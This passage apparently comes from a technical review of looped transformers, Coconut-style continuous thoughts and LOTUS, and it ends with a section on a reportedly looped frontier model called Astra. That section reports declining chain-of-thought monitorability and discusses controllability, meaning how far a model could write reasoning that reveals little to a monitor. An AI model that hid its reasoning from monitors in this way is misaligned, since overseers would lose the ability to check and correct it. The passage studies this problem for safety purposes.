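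The researchers suspected that the state entering the loop determines which of these happens. They froze a trained network F and added a small linear layer J that adjusts the state h before one further loop:

hₜ₊₁ = F(J(hₜ))

J changes each token position separately, so it alone cannot follow a link. With one version of J, the network advanced one node beyond the eight-hop answer in 99.6 percent of cases, compared with 48.2 percent without J. With another version, the same frozen network advanced two nodes in 98.2 percent of cases.

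Wu and colleagues traced this choice to attention. They ran a network with each version of J and copied the second layer's attention patterns from the two-node run into the one-node run. The one-node run kept its own vectors and changed only where it read them from. This raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1 to 65.9 percent on average across three networks.

J seems to select among operations that the network has already learned. In networks trained to predict every intermediate node, J produced a one-node move every time but a two-node move only 13.2 percent of the time. In networks trained only on the final answer, it produced the one-node move 66.5 percent of the time and the two-node move 50.5 percent of the time. Control also weakened with repeated use. Applying the one-node version in three successive loops brought the network to the right node only 56.3 percent of the time.

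The method also worked on the larger Ouro model. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro to track a letter through up to four transfers between people, then froze the model and trained J on up to eight transfers. The model answered 251 of 256 eight-transfer questions correctly in four loops with J, and none without it.

These results are compatible with the repeating stages. An attention head that reads only the next node and one that reads only the node after it both have a mixing score of 0. An ordinary model also goes through similar stages on every prompt while computing different answers. Sharing weights therefore restricts a looped model less than it might seem, because different loops can do different jobs as long as the block has enough capacity for all of them.

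### If the end state does not depend on the path

Huginn's state usually settles to about the same value from any random start, which researchers call path independence. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, argue that near a fixed point, the end state can stand in for all the states that led to it. A fixed point z* satisfies

z* = F(z*; x)

where x is the input. The equation contains neither the starting state nor the number of loops. If only the end state matters, it is hard to see how the loops could be successive steps of reasoning.

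If the path is unimportant, every loop should be able to read the final loop's attention cache instead of its own. Huang and colleagues report that this change barely affects Huginn's score on GSM8K but makes Ouro's collapse. Zhu and colleagues saw almost no loss when Ouro shared its last cache while generating answers, so the result for Ouro may depend on how the cache is shared.

Huang and colleagues trained their own 1.6-billion-parameter models on 344 billion tokens, and the results show more clearly that path independence depends on training. When training always used five loops, sharing the cache cut the model's GSM8K score from 50.6 to 21.2 percent. When the number of loops varied around five, following a distribution the model learned during training, sharing the cache lowered the average score on seven other benchmarks by at most 0.4 points.

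However, a process can converge to a fixed point and still need every step to get there. Newton's method finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing a guess g with (g + 2/g)/2. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. Starting from 3, it gives 1.8333, 1.4621, 1.4150 and 1.4142. Both starting points lead to the same result, even though each guess is calculated from the one before.

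The steps can also be logical. To find every town connected to a starting town by road, a search can mark the town's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until no new towns appear. The finished map is a fixed point. The search still cannot mark a town ten roads away until it has marked the town before it.

Designers of looped models have long had such procedures in mind. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes a one-layer looped model meant to imitate algorithms that learn a function from examples, and to keep its answer however long it runs. *Solve the Loop* (2026) argues that looped language models often approximate a fixed-point computation but stop after a set number of loops. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that a network that always converges is trivial to build, but a useful one must reach different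 fixed points for different inputs.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a language model needs its loops to reach the end state. They trained a "student" network, the size of a single pass through the recurrent block, to predict the state after five loops from the prelude's output. They used the student, followed by one real loop, only to process the prompt. The original model then generated the answer with five loops as usual.

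| How the 1.6-billion-parameter model read the prompt | GSM8K | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 loop | 6.2% | 48.0% |
| 2 loops | 33.1% | 55.0% |
| 3 loops | 44.3% | 58.4% |
| 5 loops | 47.9% | 60.0% |
| Student, then 1 loop | 32.9% | 55.5% |

The student and the real loop together have the same depth as two loops and performed about as well. Training the student to jump to the end state did not replace the remaining loops. The student's average deficit grew with model size, from 1.0 point at 100 million parameters to 4.5 points at 1.6 billion. The student trained on a quarter as much text as the original model, so a better-trained one might close some of the gap.

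A comparison with ordinary models trained on the same text also suggests that looping helps. The looped model has four layers of weights and an effective depth of 12. An ordinary four-layer model averaged 51.1 percent on the seven benchmarks and a 12-layer one averaged 61.5 percent, so looping recovered most of the difference. On GSM8K, the ordinary models scored 7.2 and 48.8 percent. The researchers trained each model only once, but this is one of the better results for looping in language models on the test of response to depth.

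Neither comparison shows what the loops compute. They might produce partial results, like the towns found so far, or rough versions of the answer, like the guesses in Newton's method. Only partial results would resemble the way Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Texas on the way to Austin. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to examine and replace states before they settle. Huang and colleagues found that Huginn's tokens settle after different numbers of loops and not necessarily in the order of the text, so the point at which to do this varies.

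### Turning ordinary models into looped ones

Researchers can also convert an ordinary model into a looped one. If its layers could already work this way, the conversion should be easy. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* describes how to convert three small models, including the Llama model that Blayney and colleagues studied.

TinyLlama, for example, has 22 layers. The researchers used the first four as the prelude, layers 11 to 18 as the recurrent block and the last four as the coda. They removed layers 5 to 10 and added a small matrix that combines the prelude's output with the looped state. They then trained the model further, gradually raising the average number of loops.

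The inherited weights helped a great deal. In a separate test, the researchers trained two looped models for 120 billion tokens, one starting from Llama's layers and the other from random weights. They estimated that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

Removing layers from TinyLlama damaged its general language ability. The researchers trained the shortened model on 26 billion tokens of educational web text to repair the damage, then on 26 billion tokens that included mathematics. They gave the ordinary TinyLlama the same training.

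| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TinyLlama | 45.2% | 36.5% | 44.4% |
| Looped TinyLlama, 1 loop | 26.5% | 31.6% | 36.2% |
| Looped TinyLlama, 32 loops | 51.2% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

With 32 loops, the converted model did better at maths and about as well on the other two tests, despite having 27 percent fewer parameters (excluding token embeddings). Without the repair phase, it scored only 32.7 percent on ARC-Challenge.

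The successful conversion shows that the middle layers of an ordinary model are a good starting point for a loop. Every layer adds its result to the same hidden state, so the output of layer 18 is similar enough to the usual input of layer 11 for training to connect them. But the conversion does not show that TinyLlama was already repeating a procedure, because the extra training could have taught it to.

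Converted models could still be better proxies than models built as loops from the start, because they inherit most of their weights and knowledge from an ordinary parent. The converted Llama also keeps its parent's stages. Researchers could replace an intermediate result, such as Texas, in both the parent and the converted model and compare the effects.

### Repeating layers without training

A stricter test is to repeat an ordinary model's layers without further training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that simply running a block of middle layers again usually made the model worse. The block adds an update to the state, so running it twice adds roughly twice the update, and the later layers then receive a state unlike those they were trained on. The same concern arises when an ordinary model is converted into a looped one with further training,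 and *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* treats the match between the looped state and the block's expected input as a central issue.

Chen and colleagues therefore made each update smaller. With K loops, they used

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/K) xₖ + (1/K) g(xₖ)

With two loops, the state moves halfway towards the block's output, the block calculates a new output from there, and the state moves halfway again. The aim is to reach the original endpoint more accurately, not to go beyond it.

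The benefit was small and depended on how many layers they repeated. These are the results for a 28-layer Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over 16 tasks:

| Middle layers repeated | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 points |
| 4 | +0.55 points |
| 6 | −0.82 points |
| 12 | −0.63 points |
| All 28 | −27.73 points |

Across the tested models, the largest gains were on knowledge-heavy multiple-choice questions, such as 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This fits the idea that smaller updates make an existing calculation slightly more accurate, but gives little reason to think that the model carries out more steps of reasoning.

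The stages of inference help explain why repeating all the layers fails. The last layers prepare a next-word prediction, which the first layers were not trained to process. Ouro learned during training to convert its state back at the start of each loop, but Qwen3's training did not require this. Neighbouring middle layers do similar work on similar states, so repeating a few of them disrupts the model less.

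Biran and colleagues had more success when they reran layers on failed two-hop questions, but they accepted any choice of layers that worked. Chen and colleagues had to choose the layers in advance, as a model would in normal use. Rerunning an ordinary model's layers may therefore complete some failed chains, but without training the model cannot select which layers to rerun or when.

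## Coconut: reasoning in continuous thoughts

A looped model does extra computation at the positions the text already has, while Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", adds new positions. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used Coconut to teach a language model to replace its written reasoning with continuous thoughts, which are hidden states that the model feeds back as input. These thoughts help with arithmetic, but on logic puzzles, where Coconut scores highest, pretrained models often do just as well when researchers remove them.

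### How a thought replaces a written step

In written reasoning, the next forward pass starts from the token the model has just written. In Coconut, it starts from the last hidden state itself. If the thoughts begin after position i, the model receives the inputs

e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂, …

where e(x) is the input vector of token x and h is the hidden state after the last layer at each position. A special marker opens the series of thoughts and another closes it, and the model then returns to writing. Hao and colleagues set the number of thoughts in advance.

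A model with n thoughts needs n + 1 forward passes before it can answer. The main experiments use GPT-2, which has 12 layers, so six thoughts allow a chain of computation 7 × 12 = 84 layers long.

Like Coconut, Ouro sends the output of its whole stack back to the first layer, but at every position, and the new state replaces the old one. Coconut adds depth only at the end of the sequence, where each thought occupies its own position and can attend to all the earlier thoughts. In this respect Coconut is closer to a written chain of thought than to a loop.

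The model learns to use thoughts through a curriculum that removes the written steps one at a time. Suppose the question is whether Tom is a zib or a fep, and the written solution has three steps.

| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tom is a dax. Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a zib. |
| 1 | 1 thought, then: Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a zib. |
| 2 | 2 thoughts, then: Every wug is a zib. |
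| 3 | 3 thoughts |

At each stage, the training signal comes only from the text after the thoughts. A thought therefore only has to help the model predict what follows, and need not encode the step it replaced. For maths problems, the researchers replaced written steps with two thoughts each over three stages, then dropped any steps that remained.

### What the thoughts add

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories. The task in ProntoQA is to determine whether a statement follows from a list of rules. In ProsQA, which they created, the rules form a network with an average of 23 points and 36 links. The task is to identify which of two categories an individual belongs to, and the shortest chain of links to the correct category averages 3.8 steps.

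| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer at once | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Curriculum without thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Curriculum with blank tokens as thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA, and on GSM8K it scored about four fifths as high in a third of the time. But the last two rows show that the curriculum produced nearly all of the gain on logic puzzles. A model trained through the same stages without the continuous thoughts scored within two points of Coconut on ProsQA.

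The continuous thoughts helped more on GSM8K, where they added 12.5 points over the curriculum alone. Coconut's lead over iCoT, an earlier method, was smaller, at about four points. iCoT removes written steps token by token and adds no thoughts, and it scored 30.0 percent.

Without the curriculum, a model using continuous thoughts did no better than one that answered immediately. A model that can feed back its hidden state does not necessarily learn to reason with it. In one of Huginn's failed training runs, the model similarly learned to ignore its loops.

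### Several paths in one vector

Unlike a written step, which names one category, a vector can in principle represent several. Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut uses this to search a network breadth-first, following all branches at once.

The evidence comes from stopping the thoughts early and making the model continue in text. In one puzzle, four categories were possible first steps from an individual called Alex. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 33 percent, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 87 percent to "rorpus", which follows from a different first step, "grimpus". The choice of "lempus" was therefore not fixed after the first thought. Across the test set, the model's estimates were more accurate for categories close to the end of a chain, which would explain why delaying a choice helps.

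This evidence is at most suggestive, because an ordinary language model also spreads probability over several words before it writes one, and that does not mean it is exploring the consequences of each.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show exactly how such a search could work. Take a network with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and H→G, and ask whether A leads to F or to G. In their construction, each thought is an equal mixture of the input vectors of every point reached so far:

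t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over every v in V_c

Here V_c is the set of points within c links of the start, |V_c| is its size, and u_v is the input vector of point v.

| Thought | Points in the mixture |
|---|---|
| Start | A |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F |

To answer, the model compares the last thought with the vectors for F and G. The vectors are at right angles to each other, so the match with F is 1/√6, or about 0.41, and the match with G is zero. A written chain would have to go to either B or C at the first step. If it went to B, it would reach a dead end at D and have to go back.

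Two layers are enough for each step. The first layer copies both ends of each link onto the marker that follows it in the prompt. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link that starts from a point in its mixture and adds the point where that link ends. A feed-forward network then removes faint traces of other points and gives the remaining points equal weight again.

By the theorem, a two-layer transformer can solve this problem for any network up to a given size if it has slightly more thoughts than the network's diameter (the longest of the shortest routes between its points). The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that reasons in writing takes on the order of n² steps for n points, but the paper does not prove that written reasoning needs that many. The construction also needs a hidden state whose width grows in proportion to the size of the vocabulary.

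Continuous thoughts search many paths in parallel, but each thought extends the search by only one link. A path of eight links takes eight thoughts, whereas the doubling method covers it in three loops once it has found where each single link leads.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them using continuous thoughts. With written reasoning, networks of the same size solved about 75 percent, and a 12-layer network solved 83 percent. The trained network resembled the construction. At the first step, its average attention score was 2.12 for links from points it had reached and 0.04 for other links. Its thoughts were also more similar to the vectors of reachable points than to those of unreachable ones.

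However, the mixture favoured the correct path. By the fourth step, links on that path scored 2.23, while reachable links in general scored 0.29. The curriculum had always shown the correct path, which might explain the preference, but a network trained on randomly chosen points at the right distance developed a similar one. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), analyses a simplified two-layer model and finds that the strength with which it follows links stays bounded during training, so the model keeps some weight on several paths.

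### Do models use their thoughts?

The network in that experiment had only two layers and was trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared networks of this kind with pretrained models fine-tuned to use Coconut. They removed the continuous thoughts at test time and measured the change in accuracy. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, ran the same test on GPT-2 with logic and maths tasks.

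| Model | Task | With thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | ProsQA | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Pretrained SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | ProsQA | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Pretrained GPT-2 (Aswal and colleagues) | ProsQA | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | Simplified ProsQA | 94.5% | 13.8% |
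| Pretrained GPT-2 (Aswal and colleagues) | GSM8K | 35.7% | 7.7% |

The pretrained models did not need continuous thoughts to solve ProsQA. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues decoded GPT-2's hidden states, the final answer was already the top candidate before the first thought and remained so. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the top candidate was at first the next category on the path and became the final answer only at the end.

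The large drops in the other two rows probably exaggerate how much the thoughts contribute, because a model that has always had thoughts may malfunction without them. On GSM8K, 7.7 percent is less than half the score of a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. The two-layer network's 13.8 percent is far below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options, so it may often have named neither option.

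Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining discourages mixtures of tokens because it rewards a model for settling on one token in its last layers. They gave the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model an equal blend of several tokens as input. The fully trained model's output settled on a few candidates in the last layers, while the output of a copy with random weights did not. This tendency grew steadily during pretraining.

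The benefit of continuous thoughts may also depend on the network's depth. Among networks of about 15 million parameters trained from scratch, one with 2 wide layers scored 96.0 percent with thoughts and 30.9 percent without, while one with 12 narrow layers scored 72.4 percent with them and 70.0 percent without. The deeper network may have had enough layers to do most of the computation in one pass, although it was also much narrower.

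The apparent breadth-first search did not depend on continuous thoughts either, and seems to come from the curriculum. Aswal and colleagues repeated the probing experiment on a model trained with the same curriculum but with blank tokens, which pass nothing from one step to the next except through attention. Its probabilities shifted towards the correct path in the same way as Coconut's. When they changed the curriculum but kept the feedback, the pattern reversed.

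They also ran each model on a question with a different answer and restored the hidden states from the original question at chosen positions. On ProsQA, restoring the states at the question recovered the original answer, while restoring those at the thoughts did nothing to help. On GSM8K, restoring all the thoughts together recovered more of the original output than restoring any other positions. Coconut's thoughts therefore carry part of the computation on arithmetic.

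In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they disturbed a thought with noise much larger than the thought itself. ProsQA scores barely changed. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Coconut fell from about 34 to 20 percent, while the same noise in a written step cut accuracy to almost zero. CoLaR, a method that trains each thought to match a compressed piece of the written solution, depended on its thoughts for both tasks. Cui and colleagues conclude that closer supervision makes models use their thoughts but leaves less room for each thought to hold several possibilities.

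Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest criticism in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, calling Coconut "pseudo-reasoning". They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, an exam benchmark, and swapped the reasoning between questions. Swapping written reasoning cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.8 to 43.4 percent, while swapping continuous thoughts barely changed it, from 60.9 to 61.0 percent. Across the four models, swapping changed 53 to 75 percent of the answers that followed written reasoning and 8 to 23 percent of those that followed continuous thoughts.

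But these models were trained with Coconut on ProntoQA, where the original ablation had already shown the thoughts to be unnecessary, and MMLU is a very different test. The models were therefore unlikely to have learned to use the thoughts for exam questions.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on misleading data, in one experiment adding passages to the training questions that hinted at the correct answer. The model scored nearly 100 percent when a test passage hinted at the right answer, 13 percent when there was no hint and almost zero when the passage hinted at a wrong one. They did not train a model on the same data with written reasoning throughout, so Coconut may not have caused this reliance on hints. The reliance jumped when the first continuous thoughts replaced written steps, but by then the model had also had more training.

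*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) uses 405 pairs of ProsQA questions to track when the thoughts lose their influence over the curriculum. In the middle stages, the model increasingly kept its original answer when a counterfactual called for a different one, even as its ordinary accuracy rose.

Hao and colleagues partly answer this criticism in their own paper, where they acknowledge that the variants without thoughts do well on both logic tasks and infer that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck there. The benchmark scores are not in dispute, since Zhang and colleagues reproduced them closely, with 34.2 percent on GSM8K and 96.3 percent on ProsQA.

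Models trained with CODI, a related method, also show evidence of step-by-step computation. CODI trains a model that uses continuous thoughts to match the hidden state of one that reasons in writing. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tests it on arithmetic modulo a fixed number, where each result feeds into the next calculation. Intermediate results were readable for many composite moduli, but they mostly disappeared for prime moduli, and accuracy fell.

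A model that doesn't use its thoughts may still be reasoning, although researchers often say it is taking a "shortcut". A path of about four links can fit into GPT-2's 12 layers, so the model could trace it in one forward pass or work backwards from the two possible answers. It could also rely on some regularity in how the puzzles were made. Removing the thoughts can't distinguish these possibilities, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have moved its reasoning inside the forward pass.

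### The gap at larger scale

Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's advantage over answering immediately on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, was smaller for a larger model. Coconut raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 26.0 to 31.7 percent, but that of an 8-billion-parameter one only from 42.2 to 43.6 percent. They suggest that larger models have had so much training on language that switching to continuous thoughts is harder for them.

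Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, report that earlier latent methods match written reasoning in GPT-2 but fall behind it in models above 1 billion parameters. The table gives GSM8K scores, some of which they took from earlier papers. LOTUS is their own looped method, and SIM-CoT trains an extra decoder to reconstruct each written step from its thought.

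| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% |
| Answer at once | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| Coconut | 36.6% | 33.2% | not reported |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| LOTUS | 44.1% | 57.3% | 70.0% |

Coconut trailed written reasoning by 6 points in GPT-2 and 25 points at 1 billion parameters. SIM-CoT reports that Coconut's thoughts become nearly identical in larger models, and that training collapses as the number of thoughts increases. CODI with SIM-CoT trailed written reasoning by 0.1 points in GPT-2, 2.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 points at 3 billion.

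More thoughts do not reliably help in small models either. Hao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the number of thoughts per written step from zero to one to two, but a third made training unstable and lowered the score slightly. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut scored 32.7 percent with both 6 and 21 thoughts, and 31 to 34 percent with intermediate numbers. Extra thoughts lengthen the chain of computation, but the model doesn't seem to learn to use the added length.

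### Looping over blank positions

LOTUS replaces the series of thoughts with a fixed workspace. Fan and colleagues put 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25. The whole model then runs over these positions repeatedly:

h⁽⁰⁾ = f(E)

h⁽ᵗ⁾ = f(E + h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) for t = 1, …, 6

where f is the language model, which can also read the question, E holds the learned input vectors of the blank positions, and h⁽ᵗ⁾ holds their hidden states after loop t. As in Huginn, the original input enters again in every loop.

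In training, each block learns to predict one step of the written solution, with each position in the block predicting the token at the same position in the step. The model also learns to predict the final answer from the finished hidden states. When it answers a question, it doesn't convert the blocks into text.

Written reasoning needs one forward pass per token, while LOTUS updates all 150 positions together. On short mathematical solutions with the 3-billion-parameter model, this cut reasoning time from 339 to 133 milliseconds per problem. When the training solutions were in full sentences, the time fell from 964 to 141 milliseconds, and LOTUS reached 68.1 percent accuracy, compared with 68.4 percent for written reasoning. On three other sets of maths problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9 percent and written reasoning 62.1 percent.

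Scores rose sharply but unevenly with the number of loops. Separate models trained with two, three, four, five and six loops scored 14.6, 23.2, 52.6, 68.1 and 70.0 percent. The two- and three-loop models did worse than an ordinary model that answered at once. Running the six-loop model for a seventh loop lowered its score slightly, to 69.3 percent.

Converting the finished states directly into words gave the correct token of the written solution 71 percent of the time. When a problem had another valid solution, its distinctive intermediate numbers were among the top five candidates at some position 64 percent of the time, even though that solution was not in the training data. A single set of states may therefore hold parts of more than one solution, consistent with the superposition account. But Fan and colleagues read the states without altering them, so it is unclear whether the model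 uses the alternatives.

A version of LOTUS trained only on final answers scored 63.3 percent, far above the 38.3 percent for answering immediately, but the correct solution token was the top candidate only 9 percent of the time. A model can therefore gain most of the benefit of extra computation while its states remain largely unreadable as written steps. This result is especially relevant to ordinary models because the readability of LOTUS comes mainly from its training signal, and ordinary models receive no such signal for their middle layers.

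Researchers have tested LOTUS only on maths problems and with models of up to 3 billion parameters, where it closes the gap. Six blocks are enough for 99 percent of GSM8K solutions. The model has to write out the remaining steps of longer ones.

### Coconut as a proxy

Coconut is a poor proxy for the no-CoT ability of large models because the two respond differently to scale. Between GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the no-CoT score rose from 19.1 to 28.8 percent, while Coconut's fell from 36.6 to 33.2 percent. Between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the no-CoT score rose by about 16 points and Coconut's by about 12. No one has reported whether the two kinds of model solve the same problems.

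Researchers train Coconut on written solutions, removing the steps one at a time, and it fails without this curriculum. Large ordinary models became better at answering immediately without such a curriculum. Coconut also carries results from the last layer back to the first, which an ordinary model can do only by writing a token. This makes it a more natural stand-in for a model whose written reasoning has become unreadable than for one that answers in a single pass.

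The version of the experiment without continuous thoughts could be more useful. The curriculum alone raised GPT-2's accuracy from 76.7 to 95.5 percent on ProsQA and from 16.5 to 21.6 percent on GSM8K. The resulting model is an ordinary 12-layer transformer that answers in one forward pass. Researchers could swap its hidden states layer by layer to test whether it follows the links, works backwards from the answers or uses a regularity in the puzzles. They could then look for the same steps in a larger model trained without the curriculum.

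## GPT-6 Astra and recurrence at the frontier

Researchers who use looped models as proxies for large models usually assume that the large model is an ordinary transformer. In early September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had improved its next model with recurrent depth, a technique that left less of the model's thinking visible. If the report is right, small looped models share a basic design with at least one frontier model. OpenAI has not confirmed the report, and the little it has disclosed fits several designs that could work quite differently.

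### What OpenAI has disclosed

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the claim about Astra's architecture to one anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people cannot read.) Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The computation graph is the set of operations that lead to a prediction, and its depth is the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. By his account, the number of dependent steps a model can take before it writes a token had at most doubled since GPT-4 came out in 2023.

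Pachocki's statement does not mention looping, so it neither confirms nor denies that Astra loops. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, notes that an ordinary model with twice as many layers would also fit the statement, though he thinks a looped design is highly likely. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports the looping as fact. He writes that OpenAI researchers defended it by saying the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would amount to a confirmation. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later, but when Hashim asked for them, OpenAI pointed back to Pachocki's post. In early December, draganover still described Astra only as "reportedly" looped.

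The limit on depth says little about the number of loops. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, use data from the research group Epoch AI to argue that frontier models have about 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years ago. OpenAI has not published the number for GPT-4. If it was also about 100, Astra's effective depth could be as high as 200, which would allow any of these designs:

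| Possible design | Times each repeated layer runs | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate layers | 1 | 200 |
| 100 layers, all looped | 2 | 200 |
| 50 layers, all looped | 4 | 200 |
| 2-4-2, as in Huginn | 32 | 132 |

The third design resembles the larger Ouro model, which runs 48 layers four times. Blayney and colleagues found with Ouro and Huginn that two looped models can organise their computation in quite different ways.

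### Why a developer might loop a large model

Looping can save computation as well as memory. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 study of looped mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The SMELT design runs the middle half of the layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers narrowed the hidden state, then added experts to restore the parameter count. They also kept the attention cache about the same size. Their largest models had 54 billion parameters, not counting token embeddings. Based on curves fitted to the results, *SMELT* estimates that the looped design needs 6.8 to 18 percent less training computation to reach the same prediction error.

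This result is compatible with Schwethelm and colleagues' lower estimate of a loop's value, because their looped models had fewer parameters than the ordinary ones. SMELT makes up for the missing parameters with extra experts, which add little computation because most are idle for any given token. A saving of this size would matter to a developer with a large training budget, but it would not explain a big jump in ability. Raschka attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data.

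Recent looped models tend to use few loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, its developers found that more passes brought small gains but made training slower and less stable. They also tried sharing one attention cache between the two passes, which halved the cache's memory but made the model worse. Two loops were also best in LoopCoder-v2, although that model passes its state between loops in an unusual way.

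Vegesna and Dahal found that small language models of a fixed width kept improving with depth up to 128 layers. They estimate that greater computational depth makes training 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and project a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶. The projection extends a million times beyond the measured budget, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. If it is roughly right, the incentive to build deeper models grows with scale, and looping is one way to add depth.

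### Why Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for Astra, which reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. Monitorability is how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

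Raschka doubts that looping is the cause. He points out that the system card links the decline mostly to shorter and less informative reasoning, and that more capable models often need fewer words because they make fewer mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80 percent more tokens to reach similar performance, yet few people would call Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer. But if Astra is harder to monitor even when its output is as long as Sol's, shorter output cannot fully explain the decline. The text itself must be less informative, which could have several causes.

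In November, OpenAI published a study of those causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). It examined two proxies for monitorability. One is no-CoT ability, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has less need to reveal it. The other is controllability, or how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. A model with high controllability could write a long chain of thought that reveals little to a monitor.

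Pachocki and colleagues found that no-CoT ability improves with some changes in architecture and when the base model (the model before fine-tuning) has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. They call both proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

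In September, Pachocki said that monitorability was declining for reasons that did not depend on architecture. The November findings are consistent with this, because an ordinary model also does more reasoning without writing it out as its perplexity falls. But they also show that architecture can add to this decline. The important question for Astra is whether it does more unwritten reasoning than its perplexity would predict.

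A post by draganover fits a line relating perplexity to no-CoT ability in models released before Astra. On one benchmark, Astra scores about 6.6 standard deviations above that line, and on another, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 8 above. OpenAI's own line makes Astra look typical because it includes Astra among the data points. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives some of these figures.

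Some models cannot be stopped from reasoning in writing, so according to Barlark, the analysis excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10 percent of the samples and marked individual answers wrong if they contained reasoning. The analysis estimates that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50. A gap measured in standard deviations depends on how closely the earlier models fit the line and does not translate directly into minutes.

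Even so, Saunshi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in much smaller models. Their 12-layer model with two loops predicted text worse than an ordinary 24-layer model but did better on reasoning primitives. A line relating perplexity to reasoning in ordinary models would therefore have underestimated the looped model's reasoning. If Astra loops, this result would lead us to expect its position above the line. But changes in training data or fine-tuning could have the same effect, so its position doesn't prove that it loops.

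At the end of November, OpenAI also published perplexity figures for its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's argument that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Outsiders can use such figures to estimate roughly how much reasoning a new model does silently, though the estimate may be too low for a looped model.

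### Does equal depth mean equal concern?

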